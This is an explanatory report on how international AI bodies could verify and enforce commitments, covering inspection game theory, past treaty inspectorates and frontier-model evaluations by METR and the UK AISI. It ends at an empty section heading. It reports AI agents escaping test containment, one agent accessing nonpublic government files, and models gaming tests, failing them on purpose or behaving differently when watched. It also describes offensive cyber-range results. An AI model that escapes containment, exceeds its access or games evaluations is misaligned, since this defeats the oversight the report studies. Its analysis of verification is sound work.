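# Technical staff and evaluation capacity in international AI bodies, and what they can enforce

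## What would an international AI body have to check?

In the international governance of artificial intelligence (AI), technical capacity means the staff, tools, computing power and secure facilities that let a public body check for itself what AI developers are doing. Public bodies need it because states and companies now make promises about frontier models, the most capable general AI models at a given time. Some promise to test these models before release, report incidents, or keep experimental systems contained. Researchers have also studied international limits on compute, meaning the computing power that trains and runs AI models and the chips that supply it.

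Other parties gain little from these promises unless they can check whether the promiser keeps them. The problem is sharpest between rival states. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a working paper from the American research organisation RAND, argues that a state may refuse to limit its own AI if it cannot trust others to do the same, since one-sided restraint could put it at a strategic disadvantage. *Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues, 2025) uses "verifiability" to mean the extent to which states can determine whether other states are complying, and says an agreement's political feasibility can depend on it.

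### Assessing, checking and enforcing

A commitment is a binding or voluntary promise by a state or company about what it will or will not do with AI. Verification means finding out whether a party is keeping a commitment. An evaluation is a structured test of what an AI model can do, what it tends to do, or what safeguards can prevent it from doing. Enforcement means imposing a consequence on a party found to have broken a commitment.

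Evaluating a model is different from verifying that someone has kept a commitment. A company that tests its own model is evaluating it, but it is verifying a commitment only if it has promised someone a particular test or result. Inspectors who count chips in a data centre may be verifying a commitment without evaluating any model.

Proposals for an international AI body often conflate three jobs: assessing the science, checking compliance and imposing consequences. The United Nations has so far organised itself mainly for the scientific job and for discussion among states. *Can the United Nations Help Slow the AI Race?* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) reports that the General Assembly established an Independent International Scientific Panel on AI and a Global Dialogue on AI Governance in August 2025, to assess evidence and build agreement among countries. A scientific panel can describe a risk well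 without knowing whether a given company ran the tests it promised.

Inspectors can confirm full compliance with a rule that does no good. Baker and colleagues point out that even solid proof that a developer trained a model with fewer than X operations, or that the model scores below Y on a risk test, does not show whether those limits address the danger that worried policymakers. Someone has to analyze that separately, and again as models change.

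There are also reasons to separate verification from enforcement. Some devices that could monitor AI chips could also restrict them, and a state that fears a remote shutdown of its data centres has reason to refuse monitoring. Baker and colleagues advise caution with any verification mechanism that can also be used for enforcement. One of their safeguards is to require several parties to approve an enforcement action.

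### From a promise to a consequence

Five things must be in place before a broken promise can lead to a penalty: a rule precise enough to test, access to whatever the rule governs, a way to measure compliance, a finding that others accept, and a consequence. A body that is strong in four of these can still fail because it lacks the other.

Inspectors first need a rule to compare the facts with. In September 2026 the United States and China agreed to set up a communication channel for AI incidents. The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks* quotes an investment-fund founder, Stephen Wu, who asks whether the text defines an "incident" and whether a stolen model, an AI-enabled intrusion or a market crash would count. Without a definition, either government could stay silent about an event and claim it had nothing to report. Technical standards can supply some of the missing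 precision. According to Biometric Update's *Who sets the rules for AI agent identity and accountability?*, a standard can define what evidence an AI system must leave behind, but governments still have to decide who must comply, who inspects and what penalty follows a failure.

An international body with expert staff but no right of access would depend on what those it inspects choose to show. China offers an example at the national level. According to *Kako bosta velesili krotili umetno inteligenco*, a commentary in the Slovenian newspaper Delo, many of the country's most skilled technical specialists work in private research institutes, which have no authority to demand access to companies' most advanced models or inspect their internal logs. The government has wide powers over technology companies, but oversight is split among several agencies, some of which lack technical capacity.

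Access is of little use to inspectors who cannot measure what they are inspecting. They may walk through a data centre, see rows of working machines and learn nothing about what the machines are computing. When testing a model, an unskilled tester who misses a dangerous ability will record the same result as a skilled tester who looks hard and finds none. The quality of the staff therefore affects the detection probability, the chance that a body finds a violation, as much as the number of visits does.

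Other parties then have to believe the result. Evidence from one state's intelligence service may be correct and still persuade nobody else, and Baker and colleagues list the difficulty of verifying it for third parties as a drawback of relying on such work. In June 2026, for example, the US government acted before there was an agreed finding. After concern about a reported way around the safeguards, it issued a directive requiring the AI company Anthropic to suspend foreign nationals' access to two of its models. Anthropic could not verify users' nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for everyone for 18 days. Biometric Update notes that the episode raised questions about the evidence for the restriction and how anyone could review it.

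Finally, auditors need someone outside the company to report their findings to. On 29 September 2026 the heads of several large AI companies signed a White House accord on internal controls and audits. Görgen (2026), in *The AI “owners” are in and out of control*, objects that the accord puts company boards in charge of the audits and makes no government body responsible for collecting reports or punishing breaches. His piece is a hostile commentary, but Delo also reports that the accord includes no duty to notify regulators and no reporting deadline. If an auditor found a breach, the accord as described would not oblige anyone to report it to an outside official.

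### Four kinds of commitment

The evidence an inspector needs depends on the promise being checked. The table separates evidence that a body could gather without the developer's cooperation from evidence that requires access to a site, a computer system or a company's staff.

| Commitment | What an inspector examines | Evidence from outside | Evidence that needs entry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Testing before release | The model | Behaviour of the model once it is on sale | The unreleased version, with and without safeguards; test records |
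| Incident reporting | Logs and staff | Accounts from victims and whistleblowers | Internal logs; interviews with employees |
| Containment during testing | The test environment | Traces on outside systems after an escape | Network settings, credentials, tools and monitoring |
| A compute limit | Data centres and chips | Satellite images; intelligence | Chip counts, power meters, network monitors, records from chips |

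To check that a company tested a model before release, an inspector would need access to the model before the public gets it. Anyone with an account can question a released model, but that doesn't establish what the company did beforehand, and it shows the model only with its safeguards in place. The inspector would also have to confirm that the version tested is the version customers later receive. One test before launch would not be enough on the view of Federico Fusco, a researcher at Alfaisal University whose work Biometric Update summarises. He argues that a risk rating should cover the model as the company will deploy it, and that evaluators should revisit the rating after updates or safeguard failures.

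To check incident reporting, an inspector has to look for events that nobody reported. The natural method is to sample internal logs, pick out events that meet the definition of a reportable incident, and compare them with the company's reports. Employees can explain what the logs leave unclear. Sometimes the victim raises the alarm. In September 2026, for example, Australia's prime minister confirmed that an agent (an AI system that carries out tasks by itself) from the US company OpenAI had accessed nonpublic files on a government health-statistics portal. But a body that relied on victims would miss any incident they didn't notice. Governments may also have little to pass on, since, as Delo points out, no US federal law requires AI developers to report safety incidents to the government, although some states have passed such laws.

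A commitment to contain a model concerns the model's surroundings more than the model itself. Biometric Update draws this lesson from several escapes during testing in 2026, including one in July when OpenAI's agents reached the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The risk depends on the credentials an agent holds, the tools it can use and the networks it can reach. In a separate case at Anthropic, a configuration error connected systems under evaluation to the internet. An inspector would therefore read network rules and lists of passwords and keys, and would try to get out of the enclosure as an agent might. Observing the site from outside would not help. Because settings can change minutes after a visit, the inspector would also need continuing access, or at least logs that the operator cannot alter.

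A compute limit, by contrast, is a substitute for the rule states would prefer, a direct ban on dangerous AI development. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) argues that people understand the dangers too poorly to write or check such a ban. It instead proposes ensuring that nobody uses AI chips for large training runs. Inspectors would first exclude compute that could not support a large run, which spares owners of personal computers any burden, and then verify that the remaining compute is not doing the prohibited work.

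The arithmetic explains what they would have to measure. Total training compute is roughly

number of chips × operations per second per chip × share of that speed achieved × seconds of running time.

To check how much computation an operator had used, inspectors would need to count its chips and have some independent measure of the share of peak speed they achieved. For example, 10,000 chips, each capable of 10¹⁵ operations a second and achieving 40% of that speed, perform about 3.5 × 10²⁵ operations in 100 days, or 8.64 million seconds. An operator could halve the reported total by falsely claiming 20%, while still declaring every chip.

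Baker and colleagues divide the task into declared and undeclared uses of compute. For declared uses, inspectors confirm that the operator produced its models and outputs as it claims, and that the models, data and code have the properties the rule requires. For undeclared uses, inspectors account for all the activity in known data centres and then look for hidden ones. The paper describes six largely independent layers of evidence. Three are technical: security features inside the chips, devices that intercept the data passing between chips, and sensors such as power meters. The other three rely on people, through whistleblower programmes, interviews with personnel and national intelligence work. Satellite images are only a supplement to these layers and are less robust.

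Harack and colleagues conclude that states could verify rules on AI development in data centres within a few years if they made a serious effort, by installing narrow-purpose monitoring hardware and building a jointly verified data centre for confidential computations. They are much less hopeful about verifying rules on AI in mobile devices in sensitive fields such as weapons, where detailed regulation faces severe political obstacles. Baker and colleagues expect the technical layers to remain possible to circumvent until substantial research succeeds, and note that many of the technologies do not yet exist or have not been rigorously tested. The personnel-based layers need much less preparation, but their effectiveness is unclear because it depends on how many people know of a violation, how loyal they are and how well they lie. Both studies analyse possible designs, and neither reports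 a trial between rival states.

The access that inspectors need to examine a model could also let a thief copy it, which is why both studies so heavily emphasize confidential methods. A party may also refuse access. An agreement can define refusal as a violation in itself, and Baker and colleagues note that in nuclear non-proliferation, lack of cooperation can count as a sign of a substantive breach.

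### Older bodies and the present position

Five existing arrangements offer comparisons, and they differ greatly in how much they can see:

- The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which dates from 1957, sends inspectors into nuclear facilities to check that states do not divert material to weapons.
- The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) carries out the Chemical Weapons Convention and inspects both weapons stockpiles and industrial plants.
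- The Biological Weapons Convention, which came into force in 1975, bans a whole class of weapons and has no inspectorate.
- The nuclear test-ban organisation (CTBTO) runs a worldwide network of sensors that listens for nuclear explosions, although its treaty has not entered into force.
- The World Health Organization (WHO) collects reports of disease outbreaks that states have a legal duty to send.

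AI has no equivalent of the first two. Gabriel Accascina, a former official of the UN Development Programme, wrote in July 2026 that no multilateral body had technical staff who could examine a laboratory's work, and that no arrangement existed for evaluating training runs. He was arguing for a UN evaluation unit, so he had a reason to stress the gap, and it could have closed since then.

The most likely candidate is the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO), an intergovernmental body based in Shanghai. Twenty-nine countries signed its founding agreement on 16 July 2026, according to People's Daily's *29 countries sign agreement on establishing World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026). Anna Sytnik, a Russian specialist, examined the published text in *Интеллектуальное большинство*, a commentary for the newspaper Kommersant. She put the number of founding states at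 38 by August, none of them members of the G7 or the European Union. WAICO covers only civilian AI. Its permanent organs are a council and a secretariat, and its work is to coordinate standards, train specialists and run joint projects. Sytnik found that the agreement provides no standing independent mechanism for scientific and technical expertise and no compulsory arbitration of disputes.

National institutes in Britain and the United States test frontier models under voluntary agreements with the companies, and the European Commission's AI Office has legal powers within the EU, but none of these bodies is worldwide. Calls for a worldwide body increased in the autumn of 2026. On 23 November the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, urged member states to develop a multilateral framework with independent oversight within a year, according to Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework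 to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026). Accascina's description was still accurate in late November 2026, when no worldwide body employed staff with a mandate to examine a frontier model or enter a data centre.

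## Does technical capacity make a promise more credible?

A promise is credible when others have good reason to expect the party to keep it. Skilled inspectors can make cheating not worth the risk, and they can give everyone else evidence that nobody has cheated. Harack and colleagues liken rival states to players in the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which both would gain by cooperating but neither can rely on the other to do so. They say that new ways of checking missiles, developed late in the Cold War, made the 1987 Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty possible.

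Game theorists have worked on inspection since the early 1960s, when the US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency commissioned studies of it. *Inspection games* (Avenhaus, Von Stengel and Zamir, 2002), the standard survey, covers the subject's spread from arms control into auditing and environmental surveillance. In an inspection game, an inspector with limited resources faces a party that has agreed to a rule and might gain by breaking it.

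### The basic inspection game

Avenhaus (2004), in *Applications of Inspection Games*, gives a version for arms-control treaties. A state that complies gets 0. A state that violates the treaty gains G if inspectors miss the violation and loses L if they find it. Write p for the detection probability. The state's expected payoff from a violation is then

(1 − p) × G − p × L.

Complying is the better choice when this is less than zero, which happens when

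p > G / (G + L).

Suppose a state gains 10 if it cheats undetected and loses 40 if it is caught. It does better to comply if the chance of detection exceeds 10/50, or 20%. The state has 50 sites, one of them in violation, and inspectors visit 20 at random, so they have a 40% chance of reaching the right one. If they recognise a violation 90% of the time, the chance of detection is 0.4 × 0.9, or 36%, and the state does better to comply. If they recognise one only 30% of the time, the chance falls to 12%, and the state does better to cheat. To exceed 20%, the weaker team would need to visit 34 sites and the stronger team 12.

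More visits can't always make up for poor skills. If a team recognises 30% of violations, p is only 0.3 even if it visits every site once. The table keeps G at 10 and lowers the loss.

| Loss if inspectors find the violation (L) | p must exceed | Visits needed at 90% recognition | Visits needed at 30% recognition |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 0.20 | 12 | 34 |
| 20 | 0.33 | 19 | More than all 50 sites |
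| 10 | 0.50 | 28 | More than all 50 sites |
| 2 | 0.83 | 47 | More than all 50 sites |
| 0 | 1.00 | No number is enough | No number is enough |

When L is zero, the payoff from cheating is (1 − p) × G, which is never negative. A state that cheats is then no worse off than if it had complied, even if inspectors find every violation, so no inspectorate can deter it. But L covers formal sanctions and anything else the state loses because others found out, including the goodwill of its partners and the restraint of its rivals.

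The game theorist Akira Okada makes a related distinction in his foreword to *Inspection Games over Time* (2020), by Avenhaus and Krieger. If inspectors assume that a party will cheat, the best inspection plan depends only on technical quantities such as detection probabilities. Whether the party will cheat at all also depends on political quantities, such as what it stands to gain and lose. An inspectorate's staff can improve the detection probability p, but they have little control over the gain G or the loss L.

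The number of violations an inspectorate finds is a poor guide to how well it deters them. Avenhaus gives the example of ticket inspectors in Munich, where fines covered only about half the cost of inspection in 1997. A single inspector would have caught enough fare-dodgers to cover his own cost. If inspectors had checked every passenger, everyone would have bought a ticket and there would have been no fines. An international body that reports no violations might likewise be deterring them effectively or failing to detect them.

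A clean report is stronger evidence of compliance when the inspectors are better at detecting cheating. Suppose other governments think there is a 20% chance that a state is cheating, and inspectors then report nothing. If the inspectors would detect cheating 12% of the time, those governments should still put the chance at about 18%. If they would detect it 36% of the time, the estimate should fall to about 14%, and if 90% of the time, to about 2%.

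### False alarms

Inspectors can also accuse a party that has done nothing wrong. Suppose they visit 100 sites, 2 of which are in violation. They detect 90% of violations and wrongly raise an alarm at 5% of compliant sites. On average they will raise 1.8 true alarms and 4.9 false ones, so nearly three-quarters of their accusations will be wrong, because compliant sites far outnumber the others. If they detected 30% of violations, with the same rate of false alarms, about nine in ten accusations would be wrong.

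A state that has cheated can use such a record to defend itself by pointing out, truthfully, that most of the body's accusations are mistaken. Other governments will then hesitate to act on a finding, which lowers the loss a cheating state can expect and raises the detection probability needed to deter it. If the body tested every accused site a second time, and the second test's errors were independent of the first's, about 87% of the accusations that survived both tests would be right. But the body would need more staff, and a second team that used the same faulty method could repeat the first team's mistake.

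Avenhaus adds false alarms to the game itself. Let α be the chance that inspectors wrongly accuse a state that complies, and F what the accusation costs it. Compliance is now worth −αF instead of 0, and the condition becomes

p > (G + αF) / (G + L).

With G at 10, L at 40 and F at 20, a 5% chance of a false accusation raises the threshold from 0.20 to 0.22. A 40% chance raises it to 0.36, which the stronger team's 20 visits only just reach. The threshold rises because a state that expects to be accused whatever it does has less reason to comply.

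False alarms also harm the inspector. If the state were certain to comply, the inspector would prefer not to inspect, to avoid them. But a state that expected no inspection would cheat. In Avenhaus's model, the state therefore cheats some of the time in equilibrium, and more often as the false-alarm rate rises.

Avenhaus solves this by letting the inspector move first. The inspector commits to verifying every time, chooses a false-alarm rate and credibly announces the plan, and the state then complies. In practice, a body that might lose its budget next year would struggle to make such an announcement credible.

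With a given test, inspectors can lower the false-alarm rate only by demanding stronger evidence before they accuse anyone, which means they miss more violations. A better test, or people who are better at using it, can reduce both kinds of error.

### What the game leaves out

The basic game has a single round, but governments deal with each other for years, and repeated inspections can make a violation easier to catch. If a violation continues through five rounds of inspection, a team with a p of 0.12 has about a 47% chance of finding it at least once, and a team with a p of 0.36 has about an 89% chance. These figures assume that the rounds are independent, which fails when a team lacks the tool to detect a certain kind of violation and so misses it every time.

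The speed of detection also matters. In another of Avenhaus's models, the gain from a violation grows until inspectors find it. Suppose a state gains 10 for each year of cheating and loses 4 when inspectors discover it. With one infallible inspection a year, a state that started cheating just after an inspection would gain 6 overall. If inspections were less than 0.4 of a year apart, it would lose overall. But an inspector who finds an AI training run after it has finished is too late to stop it, however quickly the report follows.

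In the example with 50 sites, the inspectors also had a complete list. If there is an even chance that the violation is at an unlisted site, the stronger team's p falls from 0.36 to 0.18, and the state is no longer deterred. Penalties may be uncertain too. If governments impose the loss of 40 after only one finding in four, a state caught cheating can expect to lose 10, and the required p rises to 0.5.

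Random visits are also hard to achieve. Avenhaus notes that habitual fare dodgers in Munich often recognised ticket inspectors before the inspectors reached them. If staff at a state's facilities can see an inspection coming, the probability of detection will be lower than the number of visits implies.

Finally, the game treats a state as a single actor that weighs gains against losses. *Inspector Leadership*, a book chapter on inspection games, acknowledges that inspected parties comply in the vast majority of cases. The game can explain this if the threat of detection is usually enough to deter violations. But other explanations are possible, and they imply different jobs for an inspectorate's staff.

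### The dispute over why states comply

Chayes and Chayes (1993), in *On Compliance*, assume that states generally tend to keep their agreements. They don't claim that anyone can prove this statistically, and they ask how one would weigh Iraq's respect for its borders with Turkey, Jordan and Saudi Arabia against its invasions of Iran and Kuwait. They defend the assumption as useful for people who want to improve compliance.

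Part of their case is that officials lack the time to reweigh the pros and cons of every obligation, so they follow the rule once it exists. States also choose which treaties to join and negotiate the terms at length, with one another and among their own ministries, so the resulting treaty usually fits its members' interests fairly well.

Chayes and Chayes argue that most treaty breaches result from unclear rules, governments' lack of means to do what they promised, and social or economic changes outside their control, rather than from deliberate choice. They consider sanctions costly, hard to organise and of doubtful use. They expect overall compliance to be acceptable given what the treaty is meant to protect, but not perfect. They recommend settling disputes, giving technical and financial help, and making each party's conduct more visible to the others.

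They go further on visibility and argue that a high chance of discovery would deter a deliberate violator even without sanctions, because it reduces the expected benefit. This conflicts with the result for L = 0, but a small change to the game can reconcile them. Suppose a violation costs C to attempt, whether or not inspectors find it. With no penalty, the state will comply if p exceeds 1 − C/G. If G is 10 and C is 2, p must be above 0.8, so inspectors would have to be very good. Discovery would also have to wipe out the gain, which it might not do in AI. A company or state that broke a compute limit would still have the trained model after inspectors discovered the run, unless someone made it delete the model.

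Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996), in *Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?*, accept that compliance is generally high and that enforcement has had little to do with it, but they dispute the conclusion that enforcement is unnecessary. Their analogy is a school-board member who attends concerts in two districts, one of which has cut its orchestras' rehearsals by 75%. The orchestras make about equally few mistakes, so she decides that rehearsals don't matter, but the orchestras with fewer rehearsals may have switched to easier music.

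States may do the same by signing treaties that require little of them. Downs and colleagues measure a treaty's depth by how much it changes states' behaviour from what it would have been without the treaty. A shallow treaty creates little temptation to cheat, so it can have a good compliance record without enforcement.

Their model of a tariff agreement shows how this changes with depth. Two states begin with tariffs of 100% and agree to equal cuts. If one cheats, the other punishes it by returning to high tariffs for a time. As the cuts get deeper, the temptation to cheat grows faster than the benefit of the agreement, so the punishment must last longer. A 5% cut requires two periods of punishment, and even permanent punishment can support a cut of only about 37%. These figures depend on the values chosen for the model and aren't forecasts for real trade agreements.

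In the inspection game, a deeper commitment means a larger G, the gain from cheating undetected. If L, the loss from being caught, is 40, raising G from 10 to 40 raises the required detection probability from 0.2 to 0.5. At a G of 160 it is 0.8. Better staff can make detection somewhat more likely, but beyond that, a larger penalty may be the only way to deter cheating.

The evidence doesn't settle the dispute. Chayes and Chayes acknowledge that their starting assumption can't be tested. Downs and colleagues point to very little evidence of deep cooperation without better enforcement, but this doesn't show that it can't happen. Their measure of depth also requires an estimate of what states would have done without the treaty, and they concede that such estimates are crude.

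The two accounts imply different work for an AI body. If Chayes and Chayes are right, its technical staff should spend much of their time clarifying definitions, helping governments and companies run tests properly, and working out whether breaches were accidental. For example, a company whose configuration error lets a model reach the internet needs engineering help more than a fine. If Downs and colleagues are right, the body also needs people who can find deliberately hidden violations, and member states willing to act on what they find.

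Which account fits better probably depends on the commitment. A promise to run safety tests that a company would have run anyway is shallow, and we would learn little about the body that checked from a good record of keeping it. A limit on training compute would require the leading developers to give up something they badly want, so I expect the argument of Downs and colleagues to apply much more strongly there.

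### Which organisations stay active

Gray's *Life, Death, or Zombie?* (2018) provides some statistical evidence on whether an international organisation's staff affect how well it functions. It covers 70 organisations that promote free trade among their members, from 1948 to 2013, and classes about 52% as alive, 38% as "zombies" that kept operating without making progress towards their goals, and 10% as dead.

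Gray classified each organisation in a given year by whether it was active and whether its members traded as much as a standard economic model predicted from their size, distance and other characteristics. She counted an active organisation as alive if its members traded at least that much, and as a zombie if they traded less. She counted an organisation as dead if the reference yearbook she used listed it as inactive or didn't list it at all.

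Gray had no direct measure of staff quality, so she used the hardship pay that the US State Department gives its employees in the city where an organisation has its secretariat, compared with other secretariat cities in the region. She reasoned that able officials would avoid an unpleasant posting if a similar organisation offered a better one. The Southern African Development Community, for example, is based in Gaborone, which carried no hardship premium. A rival organisation with many of the same members is based in Lusaka, where the premium rose from 10% in 1997 to 20% in 2007.

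She also used a score from 0 to 5 for how much autonomy a secretariat had in practice. An organisation with no supranational institutions scored 0, one whose institutions gathered information and gave advice scored 2, and one whose institutions were the main decision-makers scored 5.

Gray found that organisations with more autonomy and more attractive locations were more likely to be alive, after controlling for members' wealth, conflicts between them, similarity in their UN voting and several other factors. In a model that compared all three outcomes (alive, zombie and dead) together, hardship locations and low autonomy were both associated with being a zombie and being dead. However, when Gray modelled each outcome separately, hardship was significantly associated with zombie status but not with death, and low autonomy with death but not with zombie status.

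These associations could arise even if staff quality had no effect. Governments that expected little from an organisation might put it in an unattractive city and give it no power. Gray doubts that governments would bother founding an organisation they expected to fail, and notes that conditions in a city can change after they choose it. The Caribbean Community put its secretariat in Georgetown when Guyana was relatively prosperous. Crime and poverty later made it hard to fill senior posts there, and a report commissioned by the organisation found that young staff often stayed just long enough to improve their CVs.

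That answers the objection about location better than the one about autonomy. Gray measured the autonomy that secretariats exercised in practice, to avoid relying on what founders wrote into a treaty. But members that value an organisation may also be more willing to let it use its powers, in which case political support would explain both its autonomy and its survival. Hardship pay is also a rough proxy for staff quality, because the conditions that make a city unpleasant might harm trade directly. And none of these organisations was an inspectorate, so the study can't be used to estimate how much compliance with an AI agreement would improve with better inspectors.

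In *Operationalizing Institutional Vitality*, a United Nations University policy brief, Gray (2026) cautions that an active organisation is not necessarily effective. She distinguishes organisations that lack the technical or administrative means to do what members want from those whose members are unwilling to authorise meaningful action. More resources can help with a lack of means, but they can't resolve members' failure to coordinate. She gives the example of the Organisation for European Economic Co-operation, which the United States created in 1948 to coordinate Marshall Plan aid. When the aid wound down in the 1950s, the organisation's members kept meeting but failed to agree on a European free-trade area. The organisation recovered after they gave it new work and turned it into the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development in 1961.

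## What does it take to evaluate an advanced AI model?

A body that lacks technical means can hire staff and buy equipment if it knows what the work requires. Much of the public evidence about model testing comes from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, and METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a research non-profit.

### Choosing a harm and building the tests

Evaluators start with a harm and work out what a model would have to do to cause it. OpenAI, for example, gives its "Critical" cyber rating to a model that can find unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems and write working attacks on them without human help. A model also qualifies if it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a hardened target when given only a general goal.

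Nobody can safely test a model's hacking ability on a real hospital or power station, so evaluators build substitutes. AISI began in 2023 by questioning chatbots. It then set "capture-the-flag" challenges, in which a model must break into a small system and retrieve hidden data. It now also uses cyber ranges, which are simulated networks where an attack takes many steps. One range, "The Last Ones", has 32 steps, from scouting a company's network to taking it over. According to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, a person would need about 20 hours to complete it.

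AISI's hardest range, Zero Energy, took five months to build, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*. It simulates the network of a company that does sensitive commercial research. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that SpecterOps, a US security company, helped AISI build it and that the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) helped review its defences. The builders planted no route in, so a model has to find a weakness they did not intend.

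Evaluators also need to know how hard each task is for people. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that METR pays professionals with about five years' experience to attempt most of its tasks, then takes the geometric mean of the successful times. Longer tasks make this expensive, since five attempts at a 20-hour task take about 100 hours of expert time. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* says the institute has timed experts on over a third of the tasks in its narrow cyber suite and estimated the rest. Only six of the tasks would take an expert eight hours or more, and AISI has few human timings for them.

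### Levels of access

The conclusions evaluators can draw depend on what the developer lets them access. The table lists types of access from the most limited to the most sensitive. Weights are the numbers that make up a trained model, so anyone who copies them has the model.

| Access | What an evaluator can learn | What remains unknown |
|---|---|---|
| Public interface | How the model and its safeguards behave together for customers | What the model could do if someone got past the safeguards |
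| Model without safeguards | What it can do with the evaluator's tools and methods | Whether a better tester would get more out of it |
| Reasoning traces (the working that a model writes before it answers) | Signs of cheating, deliberate failure or recognition of the test | Whether the written working shows everything that affected the answer |
| Internal records | Past incidents, monitoring and training methods | Events that the company did not record or hand over |
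| Weights | Internal activity, and results of repeat tests without the developer's help | Whether the model has abilities that no test has brought out |

A tester who has only the public interface can mistake good safeguards for weak abilities. In Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, an outside evaluation on real software and hardware, GPT-6 Astra succeeded on 39% of hard challenges and the older GPT-5.6 Sol on 17%. But OpenAI reports that Astra refused 91.5% of requests in the company's own set of attempts to get around cyber safeguards, while Sol refused 59%. A tester who saw only the responses to those requests might conclude that Astra was less capable of hacking than Sol.

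METR (2026) had much fuller access when it evaluated Sol in June. OpenAI supplied the final version, a "railfree" version without the usual safeguards, the model's raw reasoning and answers to a questionnaire about risk. It also told METR about some internal incidents. In return, METR signed a non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI's legal and communications staff had to approve the report before publication. METR says their review did not change its conclusions. But OpenAI could have blocked any conclusion about risk that depended on confidential information, so METR warns the public not to rely on the evaluation as formal oversight.

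Even with this access, METR could not tell whether further training would make models better behaved or only better at avoiding detection. It says evaluators would need deep access to a company's internal systems to find out, and the usual testing before release does not provide that access.

Unless a body has a model's weights, it depends on the developer to keep the model available for repeat tests. When METR (2026) moved to a new set of tasks in January, it re-estimated results for only 14 of 33 earlier models, partly because some of the others were no longer publicly available. An inspectorate could face the same problem if a government disputed its finding a year later. But Rost (2026) argues in *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* that even full access to weights and training logs does not solve the problem of models that behave differently when tested.

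### Running the tests

Elicitation is the work of getting a model to show its full ability. METR first connects the model to a scaffold, which is software that gives it tools and returns the results of its actions. Staff try several scaffolds on a small set of practice tasks and fix failures unrelated to the model's ability, such as a tool that does not respond properly. They then run the real test on a separate, larger set of tasks, so that they don't tune the setup to the test tasks.

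METR runs each task six times, for about 1,000 runs in all. The runs should take about a day, but equipment breaks, tasks need repair, and staff have to check the results. METR says the whole process typically takes at least one or two weeks.

The evaluator also has to decide how much computing power to allow. AISI limits models to 2.5 million tokens (short pieces of text, often parts of words) on each task in its narrow suite. The limit lets AISI compare new models with old ones, but it understates what the new ones can do. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 solved five of AISI's six longest tasks every time under the limit, and also solved the sixth every time when the limit was removed. AISI allows up to 100 million tokens on its cyber ranges and expects recent models would do even better with more.

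The number of attempts also matters, because a real attacker could keep trying. If a model completes an attack 30% of the time, an evaluator who runs the test once has a 70% chance of seeing it fail, and one who runs it five times still has a 17% chance of seeing only failures. Even after ten failures in ten runs, the true success rate could be as high as about 26%, at the usual 95% confidence level.

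These extra attempts can be cheap. GPT-6.2 Astra's runs on Zero Energy lasted about 15 hours each and had a median cost of $168, according to Help Net Security, so 12 runs would cost about $2,000. The US government's testing centre receives $10 million a year, about one-eighth of AISI's budget according to Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety* (2026). It could easily afford the runs, but might find it harder to spare a skilled team for five months to build the range.

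### Scoring and judging the result

Some tests have a clear criterion for passing. On Zero Energy, for example, a model must recover a particular administrator's credential. Scoring is harder when a model gets the right answer by cheating, which for METR includes exploiting a fault in the test environment or using a method the task forbids. Software, including other AI models, flags suspicious runs, and staff look for more by hand. Several people review the flagged runs before METR settles the scores.

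The evaluator then has to relate the score to a rule, whose wording matters as much as the test. In August 2026 OpenAI said it could not rule out that the forthcoming Astra had reached its Critical threshold. An uncertain result like this lets the developer carry on if the rule applies only once someone has proved that a model is dangerous, but requires precautions if the rule applies until someone has ruled the danger out. An inspectorate with limited skill could do more under the second kind of rule, because the developer would have to produce the missing evidence.

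### The simulated network attacks

Models quickly overtook AISI's tests in 2026. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to complete The Last Ones. It averaged 22 of the 32 steps across ten attempts, while the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16. AISI also ran its other range at the time, "Cooling Tower", which simulates an attack on industrial equipment.

| Range | Model | Runs in which the model completed the attack |
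|---|---|---|
| The Last Ones | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0 of 10 |
| The Last Ones | Mythos Preview, earlier version | 3 of 10 |
| The Last Ones | Mythos Preview, later version | 6 of 10 |
| The Last Ones | GPT-5.5 | 3 of 10 |
| Cooling Tower | Mythos Preview, earlier version | None |
| Cooling Tower | Mythos Preview, later version | 3 of 10 |
| Zero Energy | GPT-5.6 Sol | None |
| Zero Energy | GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 |
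| Zero Energy | GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 |

The two versions of Mythos Preview had the same name but noticeably different abilities. An inspector who cleared the product after testing only the earlier version would have missed the first completion of Cooling Tower.

AISI published the Zero Energy results on 1 December in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026). The 11 completed runs for GPT-6 Astra exclude one that an infrastructure fault cut short, according to Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*. AISI had predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve the range. In February it estimated that the length of cyber tasks models could complete was doubling every 4.7 months. At that rate, a range that takes five months to build is about one doubling out of date when it opens.

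The models had several advantages on Zero Energy that an attacker might not have. AISI had switched off their safeguards, no security team was watching the network, and one standard Windows protection was off because it did not work well in the simulation. A configuration error also gave the models more initial access than AISI had intended. AISI tested all three models on the range, so the gap between them is better evidence than the perfect scores. Peter Haigh of the NCSC said the result did not prove that AI could reliably break into any hardened organisation. But he thought it possible, and "perhaps likely", that the newest models could compromise some British company networks by themselves.

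Irregular's tests of GPT-6 Astra could have measured a more capable model, since no model solved any of the challenges Irregular rated "Elite". But the difficulty ratings are uncertain, because GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded on 14% of the challenges rated easy and 17% of those rated hard.

### Three measurements of the same model

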